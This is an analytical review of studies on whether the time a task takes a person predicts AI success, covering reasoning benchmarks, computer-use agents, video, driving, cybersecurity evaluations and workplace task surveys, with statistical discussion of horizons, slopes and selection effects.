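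Some of the agreement between human time and the length of model reasoning could come from reading. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested people and models on choosing the best explanation for a set of facts, and item length correlated at 0.67 with how long people took. After removing the effect of item length, the study still found a clear correlation between human time and reasoning length for GPT-OSS-120B. On tasks with made-up words, however, *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match across 50 items, although OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more where people took longer. In another exception, described in The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones*, DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 300 more tokens to square a number than to add and then square, even though it was less accurate on the combined task.

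On harder problems, reasoning length grows more slowly than human time. Holmes and Schmitt were testing an idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who expected the cost of a machine's search for a proof to grow faster with difficulty than a person's. They fitted

$$t_{\text{machine}} = a\,t_{\text{human}}^{\,b}$$

where the machine's "time" is the number of tokens it generates per correct answer, including those spent on failed attempts. Gowers's idea implies a b above 1, but b was below 1 for 20 of the 25 configurations. For GPT-5.4 it was 0.64, so doubling the human time raised the token cost by only 56%.

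The comparison covers only problems that a model solved on at least half its attempts, which leaves out most of the problems that were too hard for it. Holmes and Schmitt also suggest that models save time on the coding part of each problem, which can take people hours, and waste tokens checking easy answers. Either effect could produce a low b without the models being better at the mathematics.

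### Longer reasoning and failure

None of these correlations shows that models fail more where people take longer. In arithmetic, human time can predict how much a model writes even when the model hardly ever fails. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) left arithmetic out of an analysis of failures because the reasoning models got almost everything right. Hu and Wang found that the GPT-OSS models nearly always wrote more on the kinds of sum that take people longer, such as those with three numbers instead of two.

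Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* that the correlation may be a habit learned from training data in which harder problems had longer worked examples. They varied how much reasoning GPT-OSS-120B wrote on six of the tasks, including none at all, and accuracy hardly changed on five. In a set of 12 addition problems, the model also used about as many tokens for two-digit numbers as for one-digit numbers, while people took longer over the two-digit ones.

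The low, medium and high settings change the amount of reasoning only a little, so their small effect isn't surprising. The condition with no written reasoning is more informative. If accuracy barely depends on the reasoning, the amount of reasoning can't explain why a model passes or fails on those tasks. This may not hold for problems that take people hours, since the five tasks were short and the model could mostly do them anyway.

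Wang analyzed failures directly, using data from de Varda and colleagues. On 400 grid puzzles, the rank correlation between human time and reasoning length was only 0.16 to 0.30 for the five reasoning models with enough data. The difference in reasoning length between right and wrong answers was much larger. In the four models with the most results, reasoning was 1.5 to 3.1 standard deviations longer for wrong answers, measured on a logarithmic scale.

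By contrast, successful human attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed ones on the same puzzle, probably in part because some people gave up early. The quickest quarter of failed attempts had a median of 16 edits to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. This complicates using such data to predict AI success, because an average over all attempts would make a puzzle look quick if many people abandoned it.

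The evidence for models is weaker than the evidence for people, because each model had only one scored attempt per puzzle. Wang could compare different models on the same puzzle but not several attempts by one model. On a relational reasoning task, each model made only five to eight errors, and the direction of the result for models depended on whether Wang analysed them separately or together with people.

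Other data also show that models take longer when they fail. On Project Euler, the median failed attempt used about 2.5 times as many tokens as the median successful one. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested four models on 433 engineering questions in two languages, and all four took longer on wrong answers than on right ones. That study has no human times. A model's reasoning length may be a useful warning sign, but unlike a human time, it can't be known before the model starts work.

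### Which problems can still show the relation?

In 2025, METR listed FrontierMath among the benchmarks for which it wanted human completion times, because FrontierMath had a much higher ceiling than other question sets. A high ceiling matters because researchers can reliably estimate how a model's success rate changes with human time only if the model still fails fairly often.

When the strongest models pass almost everything, weaker ones may still fail often enough to measure the relation. METR found that the slope on Mock AIME was similar at different ability levels, which suggests that weaker models' results could be informative about stronger ones, but the GPQA results are a reason not to rely on this. Researchers could also restrict a strong model, for example by making it answer without written reasoning, and compare its failures with human times. The model would then fail more often,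 but the results would measure the relation for the restricted version of the model.

Project Euler is the best remaining source for unrestricted models, because it keeps releasing new problems and routinely collects solving times. But in April 2026 very few of its problems were beyond the top models' horizons, and models have improved since. Research problems that take mathematicians weeks would extend the range, but timing several people on the same problem would be expensive, and once somebody publishes a solution, nobody else can start from the same position.

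## Does it hold for computer use, video, driving and cybersecurity?

A model's horizon is the length of task it can manage, and its slope is how steeply its success falls as human time increases. A model with a two-minute horizon and a steep slope does badly on most tasks, yet human time predicts its results well. Another model might manage tasks of many hours with hardly any slope, in which case human time would barely predict its success. Many comparisons between domains report only horizons, some of which depend on an assumed slope.

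### Computer use in 2025

METR's July 2025 analysis included two benchmarks for agents that operate ordinary software. In OSWorld the agent works from screenshots of a desktop, and in WebArena it reads the underlying structure of web pages. Horizons on these benchmarks were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software and reasoning tasks. The best models had horizons of about 100 minutes on METR's own suite, which implies roughly one to two and a half minutes for computer use.

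METR took the human times for OSWorld from the lengths of recorded demonstrations and divided them all by 0.72, the share of tasks that people completed. It had only overall scores for the agents, so it assumed its usual slope of 0.6 per doubling, and so the OSWorld horizon can't show whether longer tasks were harder. To test this, METR put results for individual OSWorld and WebArena tasks at the top of its list of future experiments.

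The assumed slope also affects the horizon, as it does on LiveCodeBench. An agent that completes 20% of two-minute tasks would have a horizon of 24 seconds with a slope of 0.6, but under 3 seconds with 0.25.

Inaccurate clicking may be one reason for the short horizons. OSWorld's creators attributed 75% of the failures they examined to it. If an agent misses 5% of its clicks and never recovers from a miss, it has an even chance of getting through about 14 clicks, which might take a person 40 seconds. Such small errors can make a horizon very short while keeping success strongly linked to human time, because longer tasks need more clicks. However, METR doubts that clicking explains the poor results on WebArena, and in January 2026 one of its researchers blamed poor perception more generally.

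### Longer computer tasks

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, about 48 times longer than those in the original OSWorld. In one task, the agent must claim travel expenses by reading a policy document, finding receipts in an inbox, checking them against bank records and filling in an old-fashioned web form. A task counts as complete only if the final result passes all of its checks, which average 27 per task.

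Two annotators timed each task independently, but they recorded broad ranges such as "10–30 min" or "2–5 hours". The benchmark uses the midpoint of each range and takes the geometric mean if the annotators disagree. These times can separate short tasks from long ones but can't support a precise slope. Four models had the following completion rates:

| Human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
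|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 min | 25 | 24% | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| 45 to 90 min | 21 | 19% | 19% | 14% | 10% |
| 90 to 137 min | 24 | 17% | 17% | 8% | 4% |
| 137 to 163 min | 21 | 5% | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| 163 to 360 min | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Success falls with human time, but mostly on the longest tasks. Between the first and third rows, GPT-5.5's odds of success drop by about a third, although human time at least doubles for most of these tasks. At METR's usual slope, a single doubling would nearly halve the odds. GPT-5.5 completed one of the 38 tasks that take people 137 minutes or more. If its success rate had stayed at 17%, the chance of a result this poor would be under 1%, assuming the tasks are independent.

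The limit of 500 steps per attempt does not fully explain the drop. Claude Opus 4.7 ran short of steps or time on about a quarter of all tasks, but GPT-5.5 did so on only one task in 108, and its success rate fell in the same way.

Comparing the two versions of OSWorld gives a rough slope over a much wider range of task lengths. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on a corrected version of the original benchmark, where tasks take people a median of about two minutes, and at best 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0. The odds of success fall by a factor of almost 20 over about 5.6 doublings of task length, a slope of 0.53 per doubling, which is close to the 0.6 that METR assumed. METR warns against relying on slopes from pairs of benchmarks, because the tasks differ in more than length. OSWorld 2.0 also has stricter scoring and information that changes during the task, both of which would make this slope look too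 steep.

*OSWorld 2.0* concludes that METR's findings on software carry over only partly to computer use. It rates a task as hard for agents if five models earn less than 30% of the available credit on average, and as easy if they earn over 70%. Of the tasks that take people over two hours, 76% are hard for agents, compared with 57% of those that take 30 minutes to two hours and 44% of the shorter ones. Only 11% of the tasks under 30 minutes are easy for agents. The percentages imply that this shortest group contains nine tasks, of which one was easy.

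A short horizon would produce most of this pattern. An agent with a horizon of about ten minutes should struggle with 25-minute tasks even if human time predicts its success perfectly. The better argument from the benchmark is that some quick tasks contain a particular obstacle, such as a pop-up that moves after the agent sees it but before it clicks. Yet Claude Opus 4.7 completed two of the six tasks with constantly changing screens and GPT-5.5 completed three, well above their overall rates. GPT-5.5 passed one of these, a browser game, by writing a script that played it. The other three models in that comparison completed none of the six, so this obstacle seems to matter a lot for some agents and little for others.

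### Guiding a person through physical tasks

Besides using human time, researchers can measure a task's length before a model starts by counting the actions in a reference solution. Counting the agent's own actions is a poor alternative, because failures inflate the count. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

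*InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used such a count in a simulated home and workplace. The model being tested sees through a person's smart glasses and tells them what to do, while a second model plays the person and carries out the instructions. The 120 tasks range from storing groceries correctly to cooking several dishes with one oven. With perfect instructions, the simulated person completes all 120.

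Averaged over eight models, the success rate fell by 43 percentage points from the shortest tasks to the longest within the same kind of task, with a 95% interval of 29 to 58 points. Across six kinds of task, the fitted curve sloped downwards for 45 of the 48 combinations of model and kind. Wang and colleagues call the result provisional, partly because they reconstructed some of the labels from saved records. They add that longer tasks may be harder for other reasons, such as stricter safety rules.

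This is good evidence that models fail more often on longer tasks in a setting far from software, but it doesn't measure length in human time, since walking across a room and cooking a meal each count as one action. The length scale also runs from the shortest to the longest task of each kind, so the 43 points can't be converted into a slope per doubling of length.

Comparing the interactive tasks with a simpler version helps to explain the decline. Wang and colleagues turned each task into a single question about what the person should do, so the model didn't have to follow up on instructions or check results. On tasks that require step-by-step guidance, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 45% of the questions correctly but completed only 20% of the interactive tasks. On planning tasks, the figures were 65% and 25%. On everyday decisions, where one judgement is often enough, it answered 70% of the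 questions correctly but completed 85% of the interactive tasks. The scoring isn't identical, but the results suggest that models lose much of their success over a long interaction.

### Video

Benchmarks for video understanding usually record clip length, which predicts model performance poorly. On Video-MME, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on clips under 2 minutes and 67.4% on clips of 30 to 60 minutes. Ignoring lucky guesses, that is a slope of about 0.14 per doubling of clip length, well below the 0.25 at which METR considers a horizon meaningless. Taken literally, the trend would put the model's 50% horizon at more than 1,000 minutes of video.

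LongVideoBench contains clips that last from 8 seconds to an hour. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by only 10% from the shortest group of clips to the longest, and models usually did worse on clips of 8 to 15 seconds than on those of 15 to 60 seconds. On LVBench, another benchmark, clip length barely affected success.

Much of a long clip may be irrelevant, so METR also looked at how much footage a viewer needs to see. CG-Bench marks the segments that contain the answer to each of its 3,000 questions. When METR ran GPT-4o-mini on the whole benchmark, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points for each doubling of the relevant footage, with a 95% interval from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3. Near the model's average score of 49%, a slope of 0.6 would mean a fall of about 15 points per doubling.

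Clip length isn't human time, so this evidence doesn't show that human time fails to predict success on video questions. Someone who has to name the colour of a car in the opening shot of a film needs a few seconds, whether the film lasts three minutes or two hours. People who can skip around in a clip can often answer much faster than it takes to watch it. The length of the relevant footage is a closer measure of the work involved, but it leaves out the time needed to find that footage, which may be the longest part of the task.

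METR suspects that clip length matters so little because questions about longer clips don't take more steps to answer. A question about an hour of video may require the same two or three observations as a question about a minute. METR found no benchmark with usable human times for video questions, so the relation between human time and model success remains untested for video. Timing people on a few hundred CG-Bench questions and comparing the times with the models' results would test it directly. If questions that take people ten minutes were no harder for models than those that take one minute, video would be an exception to the relation.

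### Driving

Driving doesn't divide naturally into tasks that a system passes or fails, so METR used the average time between failures for Tesla's driver-assistance software, FSD (Full Self-Driving). If only the average distance between driver interventions is known, dividing it by the average speed gives a time. If failures occur at a constant rate, success follows the constant-hazard curve that Ord proposed for AI agents, and the 50% horizon is about 0.69 times the average time between failures. For example, if a driver has to intervene every 300 miles on average at an average speed of 30 miles per hour, the average time between failures is 10 hours. The 50% horizon is then 6.9 hours, the 80% horizon is 2.2 hours and the 99% horizon is 6 minutes.

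A self-driving car takes about as long over a journey as a human driver would, so there is no need to time human drivers separately. But applying a single average failure rate to every trip guarantees that the estimated chance of success falls as trips get longer, even if the length of a trip has little to do with its difficulty.

Real journeys may not follow this curve, because long ones tend to include more motorway. Suppose the software needs help on average every 2 hours in a city and every 20 hours on a motorway. It would complete 85% of 20-minute city trips without help. It would also complete 78% of 2-hour journeys made up of 20 minutes in a city and 100 minutes on a motorway. Applying the city rate to the whole journey would give 37%. Researchers would need records of individual trips, including their lengths and the kinds of road, to measure how success varies with journey length.

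What counts as a failure also depends on the driver. With the same software on the same roads, a nervous driver who takes over at every awkward junction will record a much shorter time between failures than one who waits for real danger. A driving horizon is useful for comparing versions of the software if drivers behave consistently, but there is little reason to compare its length in hours with a horizon for programming tasks.

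### Cybersecurity

Zhang and colleagues found an 11-minute cut-off on Cybench. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, instead fitted METR's kind of curve to five combined benchmarks, with human times from half a second to 25 hours. He found that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of about 6 minutes.

That horizon was probably too short. Peters based many of his estimates for competition tasks on the fastest teams' times, and he later agreed that this could explain much of the gap between his results and METR's. The error would also distort the slope if it affected only the competition tasks. In *extending cyber task horizons* (2025), Peters lists other weaknesses: each model had one attempt per task, he relied heavily on AI to estimate the human times, and all the longer tasks came from competitions.

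His work led to Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, and to a larger study with 10 professional security practitioners, whom Lyptus paid and matched with tasks that suited their skills. The study covered 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about 3 hours with a limit of two million tokens per task. The horizon rose to about 10.5 hours with a higher token limit.

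Three hours is 30 times the earlier figure of 6 minutes. Lyptus found that horizons have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, which would account for less than a factor of 3 between the two studies' models. Most of the difference must therefore come from the tasks, the human times and how the researchers ran the models. Since horizons can differ this much within one domain, comparing cybersecurity horizons with software horizons is of little use unless the studies used similar methods.

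The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has its own cybersecurity tasks, which require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), experts made timed attempts at over a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest. The longest takes 12 hours. AISI mostly reports 80% horizons, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 16 minutes.

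The post doesn't give the total number of tasks or the slope, but it reports that in a November 2025 analysis, the 50% and 80% horizons both doubled every 8 months. The ratio between them must then have stayed roughly constant, so human time mattered about as much for newer models as for older ones. This doesn't show how much it mattered, and AISI describes horizons as inexact predictors, since models fail some tasks that take people little time and easily complete others that people find hard.

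By May 2026 the strongest models rarely failed. Only six of the tasks take experts 8 hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt. AISI says that without the token limit, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. Public benchmarks were already running into this problem in 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 82% of Anthropic's selection of Cybench tasks on the first attempt, according to Peters.

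A token limit makes horizons measurable again, but it may also create part of the relation between task length and success. Longer tasks usually need more tokens, so a model with a fixed budget is more likely to run out on them, even if it could have solved them. GPT-5.5 solved the sixth long task every time once AISI removed the limit. The decline measured under a limit therefore combines failures from lack of ability with failures from running out of tokens, and the two would increase with task length at different rates. AISI could separate them by publishing success curves for several token budgets.

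### Long attack simulations

AISI also tests whether models that start with access to a small simulated company network can carry out a whole attack on it. The networks have no active defences. One simulation, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

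These rates are far below the same models' near-perfect results on separate tasks of 8 to 12 hours. Length may be the reason, since an error at any of the linked steps can end the attack. If a model had the same chance of getting through each of the 32 steps, it would need a 98.4% chance per step to complete 60% of attempts and a 96.3% chance to complete 30%. But the simulations also test skills that the separate tasks don't, such as deciding where in a network to go next.

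AISI leaves the simulations out of its time horizons because two are too few. In its July 2026 tests of openly available models, AISI again reported the simulations separately and sorted its narrower tasks into four difficulty levels. More simulations with timed experts would show whether models' results on them fall on the same curve as their results on single tasks. Cybersecurity has better data on human completion times than computer use, but the most capable models fail the timed tasks too rarely to show how strongly human time predicts their success.

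### Where the relation is strong

Human completion time should predict AI success well when longer tasks have more steps where a mistake can spoil the result. Interactive guidance and computer tasks with many clicks fit this description. Questions about video mostly don't, if length refers to the length of the clip. Human time should be a weaker predictor when success depends on an obstacle that appears once per task, regardless of the task's length.

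Both kinds of difficulty can occur together. If a model gets past the single obstacle with probability c and then faces a constant risk of failure as it works, its chance of success is

$$p = c \times 0.5^{\,t/h}$$

where h is now the half-life of the remaining work. With c at 0.25, success could never exceed 25%, even on a task that takes a person seconds. The model would have no 50% horizon at all, although it would still fail more often on longer tasks.

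The OSWorld 2.0 results weakly suggest a fixed obstacle that limits success even on short tasks. GPT-5.5 succeeds on 24% of the shortest tasks, and its success rate clearly declines only on tasks longer than about two hours. But an ordinary logistic curve with a ten-minute horizon would predict about 31% success on 25-minute tasks, and 25 tasks are too few to distinguish 24% from 31%. Testing two-minute tasks with the same moving windows, changing instructions and strict checks would separate the two explanations. The logistic curve predicts success on about 80% of them, whereas a fixed obstacle would keep success near a quarter.

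## Does it hold for ordinary work?

On tasks drawn from people's jobs, AI success still falls as human time rises, but much more slowly than on METR's suite. The two largest studies cover management, teaching, health care, office administration and many other kinds of work. Neither study timed people doing the tasks or used automatic tests to judge success.

### A survey of workers

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) had workers rate AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. The tasks came from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what each occupation involves. GPT-4 selected 11,768 of 18,786 tasks where it estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 then wrote scenarios of about 150 words that contained all the information needed for a written answer. Forty-one models, released between June 2023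 and August 2025, answered in at most 700 words.

The raters had at least six months' experience in the occupation and didn't know that the answers came from AI. They scored each answer from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would see it. Mertens and colleagues count a score of 7 or more as a success, which meant the manager could use the answer without edits. The same raters estimated how long the task would take a person, nearly always after reading the answers. By their estimates, the median task takes 2 hours 45 minutes, and a tenth of tasks take 25 hours or more. The July 2026 version of the study has 60,845 ratings, covering 12,078 scenarios from 6,648 tasks.

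The fitted curve is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 1.02 - 0.27\,\log_{10} t$$

where t is evidently in minutes, since the curve then gives 60% at the median length, which matches the overall success rate. Success falls from 70% on 5-minute tasks to 63% on one-hour tasks and 57% on ten-hour tasks. The slope is 0.08 per doubling of human time, about a third of the 0.25 below which METR considers a horizon uninformative.

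Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's data and got a slope of 1.08 per tenfold increase in task time, four times as steep as the slope from their own survey. This equals 0.33 per doubling, well below METR's usual 0.6, presumably because the refit pools weak and strong models whose success rates start to decline at very different task lengths. In the survey, most individual models have curves about as flat as the pooled one, so for a single model METR's slope is closer to seven times as steep as the survey's.

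Human time also explains very little of the variation in individual ratings. The pseudo-R², a rough equivalent of R² for pass-or-fail outcomes, was 0.005. When Mertens and colleagues grouped the tasks by length and compared the groups' average success rates, R² was 0.91 with ten groups and 0.37 with 82.

### Differences between occupations

The slope varies between kinds of work, and in about half of the 22 job families it isn't clearly different from zero:

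| Job family | Ratings | Success rate | Slope per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 1,770 | 66% | 0.12 |
| Architecture and engineering | 2,725 | 55% | 0.10 |
| Computer and mathematical | 5,755 | 56% | 0.09 |
| Management | 6,510 | 56% | 0.08 |
| Office and administrative support | 5,680 | 64% | 0.04 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 5,235 | 65% | 0.02 |
| Legal | 600 | 50% | −0.02 |

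Mertens and colleagues suspect that their curve is flatter than METR's because the tasks differ. METR's usually have a definite right answer, such as finding a bug, while many tasks at work are open-ended and draw on a wider mix of knowledge. But computer and mathematical jobs, the family closest to METR's suite, have a slope of 0.09, barely steeper than the average. The difference in subject matter therefore can't explain much of the gap. How the survey presents and times tasks and scores answers probably matters more.

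### Why the survey's curve may be too flat

Mertens and colleagues propose a model of their curve that helps separate the possible causes. In this model, the number of critical steps in a task is proportional to T^γ, where T is the time the task takes, and a fatal error at any of these steps spoils the result. The number of steps an AI can get through varies between attempts, with a spread of σ on a logarithmic scale. The slope of the curve is γ/σ. A curve is therefore flat if longer tasks add few steps that depend on each other (small γ) or if there is a lot of unexplained variation (large σ).

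The survey may have removed many of those extra steps. A 25-hour job often takes that long because the worker has to find information, wait for colleagues, try things out and revise. In the survey, the scenario supplies the information and the model writes a single answer of no more than 700 words, but the rater may still give the time for the whole job. Long tasks would then look about as easy as short ones, because the model had a similar amount to do in both. The word limit could instead make long tasks look harder by making the answers worse, but 84% of the answers were under 600 words, so it probably had little effect.

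Errors in the time estimates also flatten the curve. To test this, Mertens and colleagues started from METR's slope of 1.08 and added random errors to their raters' times. The slope fell to 0.27 only when the median error reached a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausible. However, they assumed the raters' times were exact before adding the errors. If those times already contain errors, the true task lengths vary less than the recorded ones, and a smaller error is enough to flatten the curve this much.

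The accuracy of METR's staff estimates corresponds to a median error of about a factor of 2. In the survey, the middle 80% of recorded times run from half an hour to 25 hours. If the survey's raters were as accurate as METR's staff, and both true task lengths and rating errors follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, about half of the recorded variation would be error. The true slope would then be about 0.54 per tenfold increase in task length, which is twice the measured slope and half of METR's pooled slope. Timing workers on a few hundred of the scenarios would let researchers measure the raters' error instead of assuming it.

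Raters can also misjudge the answers. Mertens and colleagues think that noise in the scores wouldn't bias their slope much, but random mistakes in pass-or-fail ratings pull every measured success rate toward 50%. If true success fell from 90% on short tasks to 10% on long ones, and one rating in five was wrong, the measured rate would fall from 74% to 26%. On a log-odds scale, the slope would be less than half as steep. Having two workers rate each answer independently would show how common such mistakes are.

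A lenient pass mark doesn't seem to be the cause. When Mertens and colleagues required a score of 8, the quality of an average worker, overall success dropped from 60% to 50%, but the slope per tenfold increase in task time hardly changed, at 0.26. With a required score of 9, which only 27% of answers reached, the slope was 0.21.

### What people ask Claude to do

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) instead examines real use during one week in November 2025. It samples a million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and a million records from the API, which companies use to call the model from their own software. Claude itself judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed without AI. Appel and colleagues compared the success judgements with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations.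 They consider the measures right in direction but not exact.

They then matched the conversations to O*NET tasks and compared each task's average success rate with its average human time. On the API, success fell from about 60% on tasks of under an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more. If the typical lengths of these two groups are three doublings apart, such as 40 minutes and 5 hours 20 minutes, the slope is about 0.2 per doubling. The fitted line crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success declined so slowly that the line reaches 50% only when extrapolated to about 19 hours.

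The 3.5-hour horizon lies between those METR had measured for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, about 2 and 5 hours, but the agreement means little because counting every request equally would give a different horizon from the same data. Across all API records, the average request would take a person 1.7 hours, and only 49% succeeded, although the fitted line is above 50% at that length. This is probably because kinds of task are weighted similarly in the fit, while a few kinds make up much of the traffic.

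Each point on the plot also averages over very different jobs. Correcting errors in software, the most common task, ranges from small fixes to overhauling a whole codebase. The plot can therefore show whether AI succeeds less often at kinds of work that take longer on average, but it gives little evidence about whether longer jobs of the same kind fail more often than shorter ones. On Claude.ai, software development requests average 3.3 hours and succeed 61% of the time, while requests for help with managing everyday life average 1.8 hours and succeed 78% of the time. The difference in success could be due to the subject as easily as the time.

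### How choosing tasks flattens a curve

METR gives every model the same tasks, whereas users choose what to bring to Claude. Appel and colleagues point out that observed success therefore depends on what users think will work, how hard the problem is to set up, and how much time they expect to save.

Choosiness alone doesn't flatten the curve. Suppose that users bring every task on which the model would succeed, but only a share s of the tasks on which it would fail. The observed odds of success are then

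$$\frac{p_{\text{obs}}}{1-p_{\text{obs}}} = \frac{1}{s}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If s is one third at every length, the odds triple everywhere. A model with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 would then appear to have a horizon of about 3.6 hours and the same slope.

The curve becomes flatter when users are choosier about longer tasks. They have reason to be, because a long task usually takes more effort to explain, and a failure wastes more of their time. In this example, the same model has users who try any 15-minute task but avoid most of the four-hour tasks that would fail:

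| Human time | Success on all tasks | Share of failing tasks that users still bring | Observed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% | All | 77% |
| 1 hour | 50% | Half | 67% |
| 4 hours | 23% | A quarter | 55% |

Of 100 four-hour tasks, the model could do 23. Users bring all 23 of those and 19 of the 77 it would fail, so 23 of 42 attempts succeed. The model is unchanged, but the observed slope drops from 0.6 to 0.25, which is close to the rough figure for the API, and the apparent horizon is nearly 7 hours.

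Selection can also hide improvement. If users give a better model harder work, as Appel and colleagues expect, its observed success rate may not rise. Users probably also differ in how well they choose and describe tasks. PPC Land reports that experienced Claude users succeed more often than others, and that the gap is widening.

### Help along the way

Claude.ai users can also correct the model as it works. Appel and colleagues suggest that a conversation breaks a complex task into smaller steps, each followed by feedback. An API record contains only one prompt and one response, so it doesn't show these corrections, although some records come from the middle of a longer exchange.

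Correction by users can raise success much more on long tasks than on short ones. A model with a constant hazard rate and a half-life of one hour completes 6% of four-hour tasks. If its user catches and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, the half-life becomes ten hours and the model completes 76%. Success on 15-minute tasks rises from 84% to 98%. The difference between Claude.ai and the API is in the predicted direction, but their users also bring different work. Computer and mathematical tasks make up 52% of the API sample and 36% of the Claude.ai sample, while teaching and coursework are four times as common on Claude.ai.

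Claude judges its own success, which could flatten both curves further because errors are often harder to spot in long tasks than in short ones. If Claude overlooked 40% of the failures on four-hour tasks, a true success rate of 23% would appear to be 54%. Claude may also call a task long because it found the task difficult, which would steepen the curves. Human reviewers could settle this by checking a sample of conversations at each length.

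### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes real use by people who know the models well. The company used an AI agent to classify the tasks its researchers gave to coding agents, with estimated human time as a measure of difficulty. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 across several ranges of human time. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which would inflate success rates more for longer tasks if their outcomes are more often uncertain and the uncertain ones are mostly failures.

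OpenAI also found that researchers needed to steer the agents more as tasks became more complex, and intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours. If 70% of such tasks succeeded, fewer than 35% succeeded without any intervention. Agents might have succeeded alone on more of them, because some of the interventions may have been unnecessary. Still, the lower figure is much better than 70% for comparison with METR's tests, where agents get no help.

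The futurist Ramez Naam considers such data a better guide than benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He blames part of the gap on automatic scoring, which favours clear-cut tasks over the untidy work people do in their jobs. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam's earlier reading of OpenAI's data as showing that AI can automate only short chunks of research.

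When success rates change little with task length, an 80% horizon is a poor way to show that benchmarks are too tidy, though they may well be. The worker survey is an extreme case. For a leading model released in July 2025, the equation that Mertens and colleagues fitted gives an 80% horizon of about 2 minutes and a 50% horizon of about 950 hours. The first figure makes the model look almost useless and the second makes it look capable of months of work, although 99% of the survey's tasks take five days or less.

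Growth in such horizons is just as hard to interpret. In the survey, the task length at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, while success on tasks of a given length rises by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. Mertens and colleagues prefer the second measure for this reason. OpenAI researchers now hand over longer and higher-level tasks than they did in January, so slow growth in the 80% horizon could partly reflect harder assignments, even among tasks that take humans a similar amount of time.

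### How far the results conflict

All these studies find lower average success on longer tasks. They disagree about how fast it falls:

| Data | Who or what decides success | Source of human times | Slope per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's suite, single models | Tests and pass marks | Timed baselines and estimates | About 0.6 |
| METR's suite, refitted by Mertens and colleagues | Tests and pass marks | Timed baselines and estimates | 0.33 |
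| Claude through the API | Claude | Claude's estimates | About 0.2 |
| Worker survey | Experienced workers | The same workers' estimates | 0.08 |

The Claude results don't contradict METR's. A slope of 0.6 on a fixed set of tasks could easily become 0.2 when users choose the tasks and Claude grades the results. The flatter curve is the relevant one for estimating how often Claude's users get what they asked for, but it is little help in predicting what would happen if they also gave Claude all the long tasks they now keep for themselves.

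The worker survey is harder to reconcile, because its raters didn't pick tasks they expected the models to do well, and they didn't correct the models. It is good evidence that models can write acceptable answers to questions about long jobs nearly as often as to questions about short ones. But on OSWorld 2.0, where agents have to do the whole job and pass every check, GPT-5.5 almost never completed the longest tasks.

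METR's slope may also be steeper than on a fair sample of work. One of the 2025 paper's main authors writes in a METR note that, like most benchmark developers, METR mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two. That could leave out long tasks that models can already do easily, which would make length look more important than it is. He thinks selection bias is possible even though METR tries to make its tasks equally fair to people and models.

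Finished professional work would be a better test than 700-word answers. Mertens and colleagues say the closest study to their own is GDPval, which compares AI output with professionals' deliverables in 44 occupations. Sorting such results by the hours professionals spent would show whether the curve stays flat when the model has to produce the whole deliverable.

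## Which failures does human time leave unexplained?

Tasks that take people the same time can differ widely in difficulty for an AI model. On tasks with human completion times near its time horizon, the GPT-5 agent that METR tested passed every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed every attempt at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

If GPT-5 had an even chance on each of these tasks, six attempts at the same task (the number METR now makes) would all end the same way only 3% of the time. In fact the results were uniform on about two thirds of the tasks. The variation between single attempts has two parts:

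$$\operatorname{var}(\text{outcome}) = \operatorname{var}(s) + E[s(1-s)]$$

Here the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and s is the agent's success rate on a task. The first part of the variance comes from differences between tasks, and the second comes from luck within a task. If GPT-5's success rate is 50% on each of the mixed tasks, the two parts are 0.167 and 0.083, so two thirds of the variance depends on which task the agent gets. After one success on a task, the chance of a second success on the same task is then 83%, up from 50%.

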